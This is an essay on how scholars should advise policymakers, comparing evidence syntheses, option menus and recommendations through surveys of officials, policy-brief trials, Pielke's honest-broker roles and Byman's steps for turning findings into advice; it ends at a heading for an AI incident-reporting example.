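# Giving policymakers options and recommendations rather than literature reviews

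## What the advice says and what supports it

People who train scholars to advise governments commonly tell them to bring policy options and a recommendation instead of a literature review. The advice appears in fields as different as ecology, economics and foreign policy, and researchers in AI governance have adopted it too. The reasoning is that officials have to make a decision, usually soon, and a literature review leaves them with most of the work of deciding.

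James Goldgeier, a political scientist, joined the US State Department in 1995 on a fellowship that places academics in government. In his first week, his boss read a policy memo he had requested from Goldgeier and said, "This is a great analysis, but what should we do?" Goldgeier recalls in *Policy Roundtable*, a set of essays on the gap between academics and policymakers, thinking that he was an academic and had no way of knowing. He credits a year at the State Department and on the National Security Council staff with teaching him how to answer. One man's memory of one supervisor proves little about officials in general, but this supervisor liked the analysis and still wanted a recommendation.

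### The terms

The advice tends to lump together several kinds of writing that fall between published studies and an answer for a policymaker. A literature review surveys what scholars have published on a subject, usually by author, theory or method. An evidence synthesis gathers and grades the evidence on one question, such as whether a measure works. Someone reviewing the literature on economic sanctions might sort it into schools of thought, while someone writing a synthesis would have to say how often sanctions change a government's behaviour and how reliable the evidence for that is.

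A policy implication is what a finding means for existing policy, without saying what anyone should do. In a recommendation, the adviser says which option they would choose and why. Daniel Byman (2024), in *Writing Policy Recommendations for Academic Journals*, illustrates the difference with two sentences about Iran. In the implication, he warns that efforts to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons will run into Iran's insecurity about its own defences, the differing interests of its trading partners, and distrust of the United States after it left the 2015 nuclear deal. An official learns from this where the policy may fail, but not what to do instead. In the recommendation, Byman writes that Washington and its partners should rely less on military pressure and do more to tighten economic sanctions.

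An implication can be hard to distinguish from a recommendation. Byman also counts as an implication the statement that nobody needs to stop Iran, because it is unlikely to use the weapons. An official who believed that might drop the whole effort, so the statement works as a recommendation even without the word "should." For doubtful cases, Byman advises being direct, since readers will otherwise draw their own conclusions.

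A policy option is a course of action that a named official or body could take, described closely enough to compare with others. "Tighten sanctions" is only the start of an option, and Byman adds that a scholar should ideally give examples of how to tighten them. Joshua Busby, who teaches public affairs at the University of Texas, likewise writes in Goldgeier's roundtable that think tanks want more than "Focus on X" or "Spend money on Y." They expect the author to know which office would have to act, how much more it would need to spend, and why it is falling short now. Most academics have no training in this, because they learn to find a puzzle, propose a theory and test it.

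### Several pieces of advice in one slogan

"Options, not literature reviews" is shorthand for at least four different complaints, and a paper can answer one of them while failing the others.

Monica Duffy Toft, a scholar of international politics who has advised officials for years, writes in the same roundtable that policymakers "need good — not perfect — answers fast," along with clear predictions and sound options. She gives the example of a scholar who shows statistically that a certain type of military intervention usually fails, which a president's adviser can use. If other scholars find errors in the data ten years later and publish a correction, it may contribute to the field, but officials will care only if the errors point to a different course of action. Toft adds that officials want to know how to end the war in Syria, while scholars offer findings about how civil wars end.

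Another argument concerns what officials can change, which Byman (2016) illustrates in *Five Tips for Policy Relevance* with the causes of terrorism. The general climate of ideas in a region may matter, and so may the people who recruit for terrorist groups. A government can do little about the climate of ideas, but it can watch or arrest recruiters, so Byman expects research on recruitment to have more effect on policy. He grants both kinds of research are worth doing. His 2024 guide develops this idea into six steps for turning findings into recommendations.

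Byman's other tip, "Go Early or Go Home," concerns timing. Outsiders often wait for a president or senior official to set a policy before they write about it. But most of the real argument takes place before a proposal reaches the top, so these critics end up opposing a decision already under way. Byman admits that scholars who write early will waste a good deal of effort arguing against ideas that would never have been adopted anyway.

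The bluntest complaint about literature reviews themselves comes from Dan Spokojny of fp21, a group that wants American foreign policy institutions to make more use of evidence. After a conference on peacemaking, he wrote in *Making "Lessons Learned" Stick* (2023) that "expansive literature reviews are important for academics, but useless for policymakers." He offers no data for this, only his own study of programmes that try to pass lessons to officials. He argues that officials receive far more than they can read, so a writer has to know which decision a lesson bears on. He also thinks officials lack the skills to turn academic evidence into action by themselves, and asks scholars to translate findings into recommendations. His objection is to broad reviews that aren't tied to a decision, so it doesn't apply to a short synthesis on the question an official is facing this month.

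One of these complaints can easily apply to a piece of work when the others don't. A literature review can arrive early, and a carefully costed set of options can arrive a week after the decision or depend on something no government controls. Toft's and Byman's advice would improve a plain summary of evidence as much as it would improve a recommendation.

### Where the time goes

The most concrete account of why officials want options comes from Brian Katz, a US civil servant who has worked in both intelligence and policy. His guide for intelligence analysts, *Policy and You* (Katz 2019), compares an analyst's job with a policy director's. The analyst covers one country's military and may spend two or three weeks on a paper about how that army performs in battle. The director who receives the paper may handle all military, political and economic policy for that country and several others.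 The director may have two or three days, or even hours, to draft options on all American military and economic support, and then has to get them through the government for a decision.

Katz also describes how those options reach the president. Working-level directors from several departments study the situation, draft possible responses and list the pros and cons. Assistant and deputy assistant secretaries debate and refine the list. It then goes to the deputies of the departments, to their heads, and finally to a meeting that the president chairs. Because officials pass up a set of choices, a literature review can't enter this process until somebody turns it into a choice, and the director with two days is best placed to do that. This also explains Byman's tip about arriving early, since the list is easiest to change while the directors are still drafting it.

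Katz was writing for intelligence analysts, and he warns them against prescribing policy. He wants them to judge how partners and adversaries would respond to a course of action, and to leave the choice to others. The shortage of time is therefore a good reason to write about the options policymakers are considering, but a weaker reason for an outsider to recommend one.

Byman defends long, slow work. A journal article can stay on a syllabus for years and reach a student who becomes a mid-level official two decades later. After an unexpected crisis, people can also go looking for the one thorough study of a problem nobody had worried about. The argument from time pressure applies to writing for a decision already under way.

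### What officials say they want

Researchers have asked officials directly. Political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed people who had held senior national security posts under George H.W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. Avey and Desch (2013), in *2011 Policymaker Survey*, found contact details for 915 of them, and 234 replied, about a quarter. The respondents had spent 24 years in government on average. Avey and Desch asked them how useful eight ways of doing social science research were to policymakers:

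| Kind of research | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not very or not at all useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area studies | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Historical case studies | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Policy analysis | 53% | 40% | 6% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Operations research | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Formal models | 4% | 36% | 59% |

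Of the categories officials rated, policy analysis is the closest to options and recommendations. Officials liked it, but slightly more of them gave the top rating to case studies, and many more gave it to area studies (deep knowledge of a particular region). Officials did not ask for a list of options in any of these ratings. They most clearly disliked abstraction.

Other answers support the same conclusion. When Avey and Desch asked officials how social science arguments related to their work, 69% said the arguments gave them intellectual background and only 13% said they applied directly. Officials also used arguments more often than evidence, with 45% using arguments at least a few times a week and 27% using evidence that often. Duncan Green, an adviser at the charity Oxfam, quotes a later article by Avey and Desch, which concludes that policymakers most want frameworks (which are neither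 literature reviews nor options) for making sense of the world they operate in.

The written comments offer mixed support for the advice. One official wanted broader context "to help me devise policy solutions," which leaves that work to the official. Another asked for research tailored to specific policy questions. A third, asked what research was of no use, said any paper longer than 10 to 15 pages.

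The best support for the advice comes from a survey question about how scholars should contribute to policymaking. Of the respondents, 87% chose informal adviser and 72% chose creator of new information or knowledge. An informal adviser presumably has to answer the question Goldgeier's boss asked him. But someone who explains Pakistani politics without recommending anything could also be called an informal adviser.

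Ana O'Harrow and Michael Tierney, in Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* (2015), called the survey the best existing effort of its kind but listed its limits. The respondents were fairly senior and overwhelmingly from the Defense Department, while officials across the whole government use research, often at junior levels. The respondents' seniority matters here because Katz's harried director is a working-level official. As another measure of demand, O'Harrow and Tierney read 75 research requests that the State Department had sent to universities for supervised undergraduates to carry out, and found that 84% called for descriptive, historical or qualitative analysis. These requests are a weak guide to what officials want from professors, since officials may ask students for simpler work, but they show what officials requested when they had to write the assignment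 down.

The research project that helped with the 2011 survey ran further waves in 2017–18 and 2022, the last covering trade and development officials as well as security officials. *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) states that 291 of the 3,579 people contacted answered at least one question, a response rate of about 8%. Of the respondents, 89% wanted university scholars to create knowledge for policymakers and 76% wanted them as informal advisers. The order of these two roles had reversed since 2011, but that may only reflect changes in the mix of officials and the wording of the choices. About 20% named academic articles or books among their three main sources of information on international affairs, compared with 48% for internet news and 43% for printed newspapers. With so few replies, these figures may overrepresent officials who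 already had some interest in academic work.

The researchers did not ask officials in either the 2011 or the 2022 survey to compare a set of options with a literature review. The surveys support advice to be brief, concrete and available, but they don't show whether officials do better with options than with a good summary.

### Where the advice comes from, and trials of policy briefs

The surveys don't settle the matter, and neither does the number of people who give the advice. For *The dos and don'ts of influencing policy* (2019), the public health researcher Kathryn Oliver and the political scientist Paul Cairney searched three academic databases and a selection of websites and journals between June and August 2018. They kept 86 publications that told academics or policymakers how to deal with each other, most of them blogs, letters and editorials. The advice was very consistent across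 disciplines and decades, but it was thinly supported. The publications often cited one another, sometimes repeating the exact phrasing, so they amount to a good deal less than 86 independent observations.

The advice also has a selection problem, because most of it comes from people who, as Oliver and Cairney note, consider themselves successful at influencing policy. Scholars whose clear recommendations had no effect have less reason to write about the experience. Oliver and Cairney deliberately left most empirical studies out of their review, so their sample could not show that the advice was untested. For that they rely on earlier reviews, which found few evaluations of ways to get evidence into policy.

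The advice is otherwise consistent, but the 86 pieces disagree about whether academics should recommend specific policies. Some tell them to do so, while others hold that an expert on the evidence may be the wrong person to describe or design options at all. Oliver and Cairney describe the choice using Roger Pielke's distinction between the issue advocate, who argues for a particular choice, and the honest broker, who sets out the range of choices without pressing for one. Several pieces describe evidence syntheses as especially useful to policymakers, and the British government adviser Christopher Whitty has also argued this. The advice literature as a whole is therefore much more favourable to summaries of research than the slogan is.

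A few researchers have run experiments on policy briefs, the short papers in which institutes summarise research for officials. For *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (2012), Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues emailed more than 75,000 people on two development research organisations' contact lists. They enrolled the 807 who completed a first questionnaire in time and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read a plain three-page brief on a systematic review of whether farming programmes such as home gardens improve children's nutrition. A second read the same brief with an opinion piece by a named expert who had co-written the review. A third read the same opinion attributed to an unnamed research fellow. The control group read a brief on a different subject. The team questioned everyone again immediately after reading, a week later and three months later.

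The brief did little to change strong existing beliefs, but it showed some potential to create accurate beliefs among readers who had none. Adding an opinion made no difference to beliefs, regardless of whose name was on it, but the versions did differ in the actions they prompted. This study is the closest to a trial of the advice, because it varies whether the writer adds a view to the evidence. However, no group received a set of options, the actions were self-reported, and most readers worked for aid organisations, charities and universities, so probably few were in the position of Katz's director. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, describes a study in which state-level policymakers read four styles of brief on one topic. They found all four credible and understandable, but their views of which was useful varied with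 the style and the kind of policymaker, so policymakers may not all want the same thing.

The most direct sign that readers miss recommendations comes from Uganda. In *Policymaker experiences with rapid response briefs to address health-system and technology questions* (2017), Mijumbi-Deve, Rosenbaum and colleagues asked eight health policymakers, mostly from the Ministry of Health, to think aloud as they read short summaries of evidence. The briefs set out decision options but deliberately left out recommendations. All eight policymakers found the briefs useful. They also complained about the lack of recommendations, and one objected that a redesigned version still had none. The researchers continued to leave them out but decided to explain the omission better. Eight people are enough to find the faults in a document, which was the study's purpose, but too few to show how common the wish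 for recommendations is. Wanting a recommendation also doesn't mean that a reader would make a better decision with one.

Nobody seems to have tested that last step. *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?* compared six studies of such summaries. Two tested summaries that included recommendations, and the others did not specify whether theirs did, so the effect of the recommendations can't be separated from the effect of the rest of the summary.

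## When to summarise the evidence, set out options or recommend

No trial has settled whether recommendations help, so advisers have to judge how far to go beyond summarising the evidence. Christopher Whitty (2015) makes the most serious case for stopping at a summary in *What makes an academic paper useful for health policy?*. Whitty, an epidemiologist, had just finished six years as chief scientific adviser at Britain's Department for International Development, and had also briefly been acting director of policy. He puts rigorous, unbiased synthesis "way ahead of any other academic contribution to policy-making."

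Whitty thinks research should reach policy in three stages. Researchers do original studies, someone synthesises them across disciplines, and officials then use all of it to decide. Many scientists skip the synthesis and go straight from their own study to recommending a policy. He gives the example of how best to target antimalarial drugs in Africa. A proper answer draws on several basic sciences, epidemiology, clinical trials, anthropology and economics, and may differ between regions. An expert in only one of these fields who recommends a policy is likely to miss something that experts in the others would know.

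### The case for leaving out the conclusion

Whitty's department used to ask the academics who wrote its systematic reviews to add a summary of policy implications. It stopped because the reviewers usually had a poor grasp of the real policy questions, even when the review was very good, and a weak last section undermined the rest. Recommendations commit a writer to more than implications do, so these reviewers would presumably have been even worse at writing them.

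Whitty also worries that a scientist who is working towards a policy position may, without noticing, oversimplify a complicated picture or play down inconvenient facts. He therefore wants to keep data collection and analysis separate from the policy process. He thinks a scientist can be an advocate or give a balanced assessment, but not both at once, and that officials discount papers they take for advocacy.

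Whitty bases all this on his own experience and offers no data. The point about ignorance applies less to an adviser who has worked in the ministry or talked at length with people who do. Bias is harder to remove, since someone who knows a policy well may also be attached to it. But the danger Whitty describes comes from having a conclusion in mind during the analysis. A team could remove much of the opportunity for bias by finishing its synthesis before anyone drafts a recommendation, or by giving the two jobs to different people.

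On other points Whitty agrees with the practitioners. Like Goldgeier's boss, he would not want a survey of everything published on a subject. He considers a description of a problem useful only until officials understand it and accept that they have to act. After that they need evidence about their options, and he complains that many scientists go on describing the problem for years. He would rather have one paper that is 80% right before the decision than ten that are 95% right afterwards, provided the writer is clear about the limits of work done quickly.

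Another reason to cover several options is that a synthesis on a single measure can mislead. Byman quotes the political scientist David Baldwin on economic sanctions, which critics have called a notoriously poor tool. Baldwin replies that swimming is a notoriously poor way to travel, but knowing this doesn't help someone whose only alternative is sinking. A review might show that sanctions rarely change a government's behaviour, but an official could still be right to impose them if war and inaction are both worse.

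### Whether it depends on the reader

Who should choose among the options is still disputed. Whitty has in mind a ministry like his own, where a policy team has technical staff to grade each piece of evidence and can call on trained statisticians. Many of its officials have studied economics and will ask what the department would have to give up to pay for a new programme. An outside reviewer usually can't answer that. Byman wants scholars to make recommendations, but warns that academics are often unaware of most of the difficulties officials face. Ministries may also need less outside help than they once did. In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, from Issues in Science and Technology, a reviewer of Pielke's work observes that technical staff inside government have grown in number and sophistication.

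A legislator's office may have a handful of staff covering every subject that comes up for a vote, and none who can assess a systematic review or cost a programme. If the office receives a synthesis with no conclusion, someone still has to draw one, and that may well be a lobbyist. Whitty himself describes policymakers as assailed on all sides by people with strong opinions. A scholar who withholds a recommendation to stay neutral may leave the decision to people who know the evidence less well.

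Surveys of readers are only partly relevant here. For *Evidence briefs and deliberative dialogues*, Moat, Lavis and colleagues (2014) surveyed people in six African countries who had received briefs on health policy. The briefs described a problem, the options for dealing with it and the research on each option, but made no recommendation. Of 530 people, 304 completed the questionnaire on the briefs, about half of them policymakers. They rated each feature from 1 (very unhelpful) to 7 (very helpful). The description of options scored 6.2, while the absence of recommendations scored 5.5, the lowest of any feature. Policymakers gave it 5.3 and researchers 5.9, though that gap could be due to chance.

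In another survey, *Assessing the usefulness of policy brief and policy dialogue* (2021), readers in Nigeria also gave their lowest rating, 5.4, to the lack of recommendations. In *Evidence synthesis to policy* (2023), 26 readers in the Eastern Mediterranean put it among the features they liked least. Taken literally, however, all these ratings mean that readers found the lack of recommendations mildly helpful, but less helpful than almost everything else about the briefs.

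Moat and colleagues grouped all policymakers together, so their figures can't show whether a ministry with professional analysts cares less about recommendations than a legislator without analysts. The Ugandan health officials who complained about missing recommendations suggest that people in ministries can want them too. They may have wanted to save time, or to have someone to share the blame. Still, a well-staffed ministry probably needs an outsider's recommendation less than a small office does, whatever either would prefer.

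### Brokers and advocates

Roger Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* starts from the adviser's role rather than the reader's needs. It describes four simplified roles. A pure scientist does research with no wish to engage with policy, though Pielke doubts that many such people exist. A science arbiter answers a decision maker's factual questions. The other two are the issue advocate and the honest broker, who Pielke hopes will sometimes come up with options nobody had considered.

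Pielke's book introduces the roles with a visitor who asks a local where to have dinner. An arbiter would answer questions about which places are open, an advocate would name one restaurant, and an honest broker would hand over a guide to all the restaurants. Pielke also compares honest brokers to travel websites such as Expedia, which list people's options without recommending one. When writing for policymakers, the arbiter produces an evidence synthesis, the honest broker a set of options and the advocate a recommendation.

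Pielke considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which an expert pushes for a policy while claiming only to report the science. Writing that the evidence "requires" a ban comes close to stealth advocacy, because evidence can show what a ban would do but not how much weight to give each effect.

The right role depends partly on whether people agree about the goal. Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* (2007) contrasts "tornado politics" with "abortion politics." People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so once they know where it is heading, they mostly know what to do. People deciding on abortion policy disagree about values, and more research won't tell them which values to hold. In *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007), the economist David Pannell concludes that science can help resolve uncertainty but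 not conflicting values. He thinks scientists often mistakenly treat climate change like a tornado, when people disagree about more than the facts.

Oliver and Cairney doubt that advisers can keep the roles of honest broker and issue advocate apart. They call the boundary "very difficult to negotiate or identify in practice," partly because officials often value candid opinions from trusted people over new research. An official who has worked with a scholar for two years will eventually ask what the scholar would do, and a list of options wouldn't answer that question. Choosing how to frame evidence is also a step towards advocacy, and Oliver and Cairney argue in *How should academics engage in policymaking to achieve impact?* (2018) that researchers have to frame what the evidence means for policy because a concise summary isn't enough.

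Taking a position can also be risky. Cairney and Oliver mention David Nutt, who lost his role as a British government adviser after publicly criticising the government's drugs policy. More often, peers criticise academics, or officials use academics' names to legitimise a policy.

In 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, a critic of Pielke goes further and argues that all analysis serves some constituency. The critic prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan," who admits this but still tries to help people solve a problem together.

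Pielke accepts part of the criticism. He writes that it is very hard for one person to act as an honest broker on a highly political issue, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. He would rather give the job to a committee, ideally an authoritative one with good connections to policymakers. He also thinks brokers are sometimes unnecessary, because advocacy groups together already cover the available choices. A scholar working alone can still avoid stealth advocacy by saying openly which parts of a paper are preferences.

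### Lost caveats

Advice can also go wrong after the adviser gives it. The political scientist Paul Musgrave calls it a "lab leak" when an academic idea escapes into public debate without its qualifications. His main example is the theory of the democratic peace, which holds that democracies almost never go to war with each other. Policymakers used it to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though Byman notes that many of the findings behind it weren't about changing regimes by force. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, Goldgeier was surprised that Musgrave considered this the most dangerous leak from political science and that he counted NATO enlargement among its bad results.

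Bruce Russett, who helped develop the theory, thought the Bush administration had misused it over Iraq. In December 2004 he wrote in Commonweal that he and his colleagues had consistently opposed a policy of "fight them, beat them, and make them democratic." Iraq was poor and depended on oil. It had deep ethnic and religious divisions and no history of democracy, and most of its neighbours were dictatorships. Research had linked all of these conditions to failed transitions to democracy.

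Erica De Bruin (2021), in *How Can We Vaccinate Against Viral Political Science?*, describes different ways that research gets distorted when it enters policy debate. Sometimes scholars drop the nuance because a magazine gives them little space or they want to seem relevant, and she thinks a stronger ethic of public engagement would help. At other times, politicians have already decided and look for research to support them. Urging them to read more carefully won't help, so she wants scholars to spell out the policy implications of their own work and object publicly when others distort it. Byman agrees that scholars should engage more seriously with policy, since clear, direct writing is harder to misuse.

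The Iraq war shows the limits of both summarising and recommending. The idea that scholars lost control of was a research finding with no recommendation attached, so scholars can't protect themselves by refusing to recommend, and a summary can lose its caveats as easily as a memo can. But by Russett's account, the scholars had also said plainly what not to do, and the invasion went ahead. A clear recommendation may help a government's critics more than it restrains a government that has made up its mind.

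Caveats can also disappear before publication. Busby (2017), in *Long-form Writing for Policy Audiences*, admits he is constantly tempted to make claims clearer or more dramatic than the evidence allows, because policy circles have less room for "on the one hand and on the other hand." The temptation is worse when a prominent person with fixed views came up with the idea for the paper. He advises writers to imagine what their academic peers would think, and to publish only what they'd be comfortable having their name on. His own paper on water and American security went to a discussion group, outside reviewers and senior staff at the Council on Foreign Relations, and he revised it after each round.

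Few advisers with a deadline get that much review. A set of options can help them because it has a natural place for mixed findings. If a measure worked in some countries and failed in others, the writer can list this as a risk of that option, whereas a writer making a short recommendation is tempted to leave the failures out.

### Rigged menus

An adviser can rig a list of options so that only one choice seems reasonable, even though a list looks more neutral than a recommendation. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. According to a New York Times story republished by Firstpost, Pentagon officials had offered President Trump the option of killing Soleimani without expecting him to take it. In the wars since 2001 they had often given presidents improbable options to make the others look more palatable. Trump at first rejected the option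 and approved air strikes on a militia instead. A few days later he chose to have Soleimani killed, which stunned top Pentagon officials.

In *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, Friend, Karlin and Schulman (2020) draw on their years in the Pentagon and the White House to describe a "Goldilocks" menu, with one option too mild, one too extreme and one just right. Planners put much less work into the options they expect the president to reject, so a president who picks one of them gets a poorly prepared plan. The practice is older than Trump. Peter Rodman, a senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush, complained of how hard it was to get the military to offer anything between doing nothing and thermonuclear war.

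The Soleimani case is less clear. Officials told MSNBC that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had presented the pros and cons of the killing and made clear that he favoured it. If they were right, the president followed his defence secretary's open advice, and the option was not a decoy.

A list of options rigged to favour one of them is a hidden recommendation, much like Pielke's stealth advocacy. It is worse than an open recommendation because the reader doesn't know there is a preference to argue with. Friend and colleagues want every option to be a real one that experts from the relevant fields have examined. They would also keep bad options from reaching the president, which is in tension with Pielke's hope that brokers will widen the choice. Somebody has to decide which options are too bad to include, and a broker who does so is narrowing the choice. The adviser can at least say which options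 they dropped and why.

### Choosing what to write

These arguments suggest four things to check before choosing a format. The table is a rule of thumb, since nobody has tested it.

| | Evidence synthesis | Options without a recommendation | Options with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the evidence | Nobody has yet pulled together the findings on the question | There is usable evidence on several options, but none is clearly ahead | The combined evidence favours one option, or the decision can't wait for more |
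| Conflict of values | Matters little if the question is factual | People disagree about the goal | People share the goal, or the adviser says openly which goal comes first |
| Mandate | The official asked what is known | The adviser's position rules out taking sides | The official asked what to do, or the adviser speaks only for themselves |
| Reader | A ministry with its own analysts | A team or committee that will weigh the trade-offs itself | A small office with little capacity for analysis |

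If the rows point to different columns, the mandate should come first. Katz's intelligence analysts may not prescribe policy, however good their evidence is, and the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research for governments, also stops short of recommending policies. Conflict over values should usually outweigh the reader's wish for an answer. If a legislator with two staff wants a recommendation on a subject where people's goals clash, an adviser can give a conditional one, naming the best option for someone who cares most about cost and the best for someone who cares most about speed.

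Time also limits what an adviser can produce. A full evidence brief covers a problem, the options and how to carry them out, while a rapid evidence service typically covers one of these in days or weeks, according to *Lessons learned from descriptions and evaluations of knowledge translation platforms* (2020). *Initiatives supporting evidence informed health system policymaking in Cameroon and Uganda* (2014) reports that the Ugandan team had produced three full briefs and 73 rapid syntheses by 2012, and that a few of the two countries' briefs had each taken the equivalent of two full-time staff for a year. An adviser with a week left before a decision would do better to summarise the evidence on the options already under discussion.

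One of Whitty's examples, which drug doctors should use to dissolve clots in stroke patients, is an almost purely technical question. Everyone wants the patients to recover, so if good trials favour one drug, the adviser can recommend it. Another, whether to spend money on stroke care or on primary schools, is a political question, and he thinks science has little to offer on it. An adviser could set out what the money would buy in each case, but anyone who goes on to recommend one is acting as an advocate and should say so. Targeting antimalarial drugs falls between the two, as most hard policy problems do. An adviser would first need to synthesise evidence across the disciplines, then set out options for different regions, and would add a recommendation if the health ministry asked for one or had nobody to make the choice.

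## How to turn findings into options and a recommendation

Byman gives scholars six steps for turning research into advice that policymakers can use. The first five are to start with a policymaker's problem, choose a realistic audience, emphasise causes that policy can affect, draw up a menu of options, and consider the costs and limits of what they propose. The sixth is to reuse the research in magazines, podcasts and newspapers, where officials are more likely to come across it. An adviser writing a memo for one official can skip the sixth step, but should give more space to current policy and to how certain the advice is, which Byman discusses outside the six steps.

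### The decision and who can take it

Byman uses the example of an imaginary article on why alliances between major powers fail. That's a good research question, but it isn't a decision anyone in government can make. An official in one of the State Department's regional bureaus could decide whether to propose a new body for coordinating allies in Asia, so the memo might be about that instead. An adviser who can't state the decision in one sentence that names the office making it probably isn't ready to list options.

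The most senior reader isn't always the best one. Byman points out that a president can change things faster than an assistant secretary, and an assistant secretary has more power than a desk officer, but the desk officer is the most likely to have time to read. The right reader may also work outside government, since Facebook's decisions about who can use its platform often matter more than a foreign ministry's statements.

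The options in a memo should be ones its reader can act on. Officials below the top can push for a weapons purchase or a stronger international organisation, but they can't easily drop an old ally. Byman still wants academics to propose large changes, because these can shift opinion over the years. An article suits those proposals better than a memo due within days.

### Causes and instruments

The adviser then picks the causes that this reader can change. In Byman's example, an alliance might fail because the allies have different interests or because they designed their joint institutions badly. Almost no official can change another country's interests, but a few very senior ones can change the institutions. The differing interests still belong in the memo because they limit what a new institution could achieve.

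An adviser needs evidence about the policy as well as the cause of the problem, or should admit to having no evidence about the policy. Byman moves a little too quickly from causes to policies. He writes that if civil wars are correlated with ethnic disputes, inequality or poor governance, governments should encourage policies that reduce these problems. But a correlation doesn't show that reducing inequality would prevent a war, and even if it would, a particular aid programme might not reduce inequality.

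Byman suggests running through a standard list of instruments to avoid settling on the first idea that comes to mind. The US military teaches the acronym DIME, for diplomatic, informational, military and economic. A longer version, MIDFIELD, adds finance, intelligence, law and development. An adviser can imagine asking someone from each agency what it could contribute or, better, interview them. Many of the ideas will fail immediately, and others may work only in combination. Governments rarely rely on one instrument, so a finding that sanctions fail by themselves is of limited use to an official who would combine them with diplomacy.

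### Describing each option

Like Busby, Shaikh (2025) says in *Career Advice for Policy Researchers* that a recommendation should specify who would act and what it would cost. Shaikh, who has spent eight years in think tanks, also wants researchers to estimate the staff needed and be honest about political constraints and trade-offs. Officials need the same details about each option to compare the options.

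Bilger (2025), in *Are you going to develop policy recommendations?*, says a recommendation needs a context, defined actors, a focus on action and outcome, and a constructive tone. These requirements are harder to meet than they look. Her example suggests that existing advisory services could consider adding trained counsellors or mentors to help young refugees find housing. This is much better than a call for more support, but it doesn't name a particular service or estimate how many counsellors it would take, so nobody could budget for it.

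Current policy needs an equally careful description, and Byman warns that outsiders often caricature it. A policy usually serves several goals at once, and official documents can mislead. The 2017 National Security Strategy, for example, endorsed a strong role for American leadership while President Trump was criticising traditional allies. Byman suggests researching the origins of current policy as a separate topic and asking officials why they rejected the alternatives.

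### Comparing the options

The list of options has to include the status quo because nobody can judge an option without comparing it with the alternatives. Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, used this principle to explain why governments were increasingly imposing sanctions while scholars kept concluding that they didn't work. One database listed 170 cases since the First World War, 50 of which had begun in the 1990s. Baldwin thought scholars were asking whether sanctions achieved their goals, while policymakers had to decide whether to use them. To decide, policymakers needed to know how effective sanctions would be, for which goals and targets, at what cost, and compared with which alternatives, but very few studies made that last comparison.

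Suppose a concession from another country is worth 100 points to a government. War has a 90% chance of winning it, but the government would lose 80 points either way. Sanctions have a 30% chance, and it would lose 5. On average, war gains the government 10 points (90 minus 80) and sanctions gain it 25 (30 minus 5), so it should choose sanctions even though they usually fail. If it would lose only 40 points by going to war, war would gain it 50 on average and sanctions would be the wrong choice, although nothing about the sanctions had changed.

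Baldwin adds a point from Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions. Comparing an expensive option that does a lot with a cheap one that does a little is fair only if the cheap one is combined with whatever else the savings could buy.

The method needs a single scale, so where values clash the adviser has to show how each option does on each goal instead.

Byman also tells scholars to ask of any proposal, "Why is this not being done already?" Perhaps nobody has thought of it, but more likely another agency objected, an earlier attempt failed or the money went elsewhere. An adviser who knows the reason can prepare a fallback. Byman's example is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States left. If domestic politics makes it hard to rejoin, bilateral agreements could still bring some of the same security benefits.

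### Recommending, and admitting doubt

The recommendation should come last, partly because Whitty warns that a writer with a conclusion in mind may bend the analysis towards it. Advisers can guard against this by writing down their estimates before they compare the options.

How scholars word their doubts can change a policymaker's decision. Byman notes that "sanctions always fail" and "sanctions usually fail" have very different implications for policy. He wants scholars to be open about the limits of their research and still give clear advice.

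In a memo, it helps to separate confidence in the facts from confidence in the choice. An adviser may have only a rough idea of how much a programme would save but be sure it is worthwhile, because even the lowest plausible saving exceeds the cost. Another may know the figures precisely and still hesitate because two options are almost equally good. The official mainly needs to know how confident the adviser is in the choice and which one or two facts would change that choice. Doubts that wouldn't affect the decision can go in an appendix.

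### How recommendations go wrong

Sometimes the findings are good but the recommendations don't follow from them. Byman reports Judge Richard Posner's criticism of the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks. Posner pointed out that the FBI was the only intelligence agency that had shown major structural failures, yet the Commission proposed major institutional changes at the other agencies and not at the FBI. The report also indicated that the CIA's paramilitary operations were effective and agile, but recommended moving them to the Defense Department. In his review essay *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), Richard Falkenrath, a former White House security official, praised the report's history, but he too argued that its recommendations weren't based on that history.

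Byman allows that the recommendations may have been good. But a reader who trusted them because the history was excellent trusted them for the wrong reason. An adviser can catch this by writing the supporting finding next to each recommendation. If the finding shows that the present arrangement works, the adviser needs another reason to recommend changing it.

Other recommendations are empty. In Foreign Policy, Byman and Jeremy Shapiro mocked 11 of them, including calls for the president to show leadership, for a strategy on some problem, and for more attention to it. A call for leadership leaves out the hard part, which is what a president can do against domestic opposition. The government nearly always has a strategy already, and a critic who claims otherwise avoids describing it and proposing a better one. Byman and Shapiro would be more impressed by someone who named an issue that deserved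 less attention. They admit to having used such phrases themselves, since a vague proposal takes less work and carries less professional risk than one that critics can pick apart. A quick test is whether any sensible person would argue for the opposite, as no one would for weak leadership.

A recommendation can also follow from the evidence and still overlook side effects. Kenneth Pollack finds that American efforts to train Arab militaries on an American model are bound to fail because the political, cultural and institutional settings differ so much. Ending the training would follow from that finding, but Byman explains that it would anger the elites of allied governments, because the training also helps maintain relations with them. Pollack therefore recommends changing how the United States trains these forces. A writer who looked only at their performance in battle would have missed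 the diplomatic benefit, so it helps to ask what else a failing policy does for the people who keep it going.

### An invented example: reporting AI incidents

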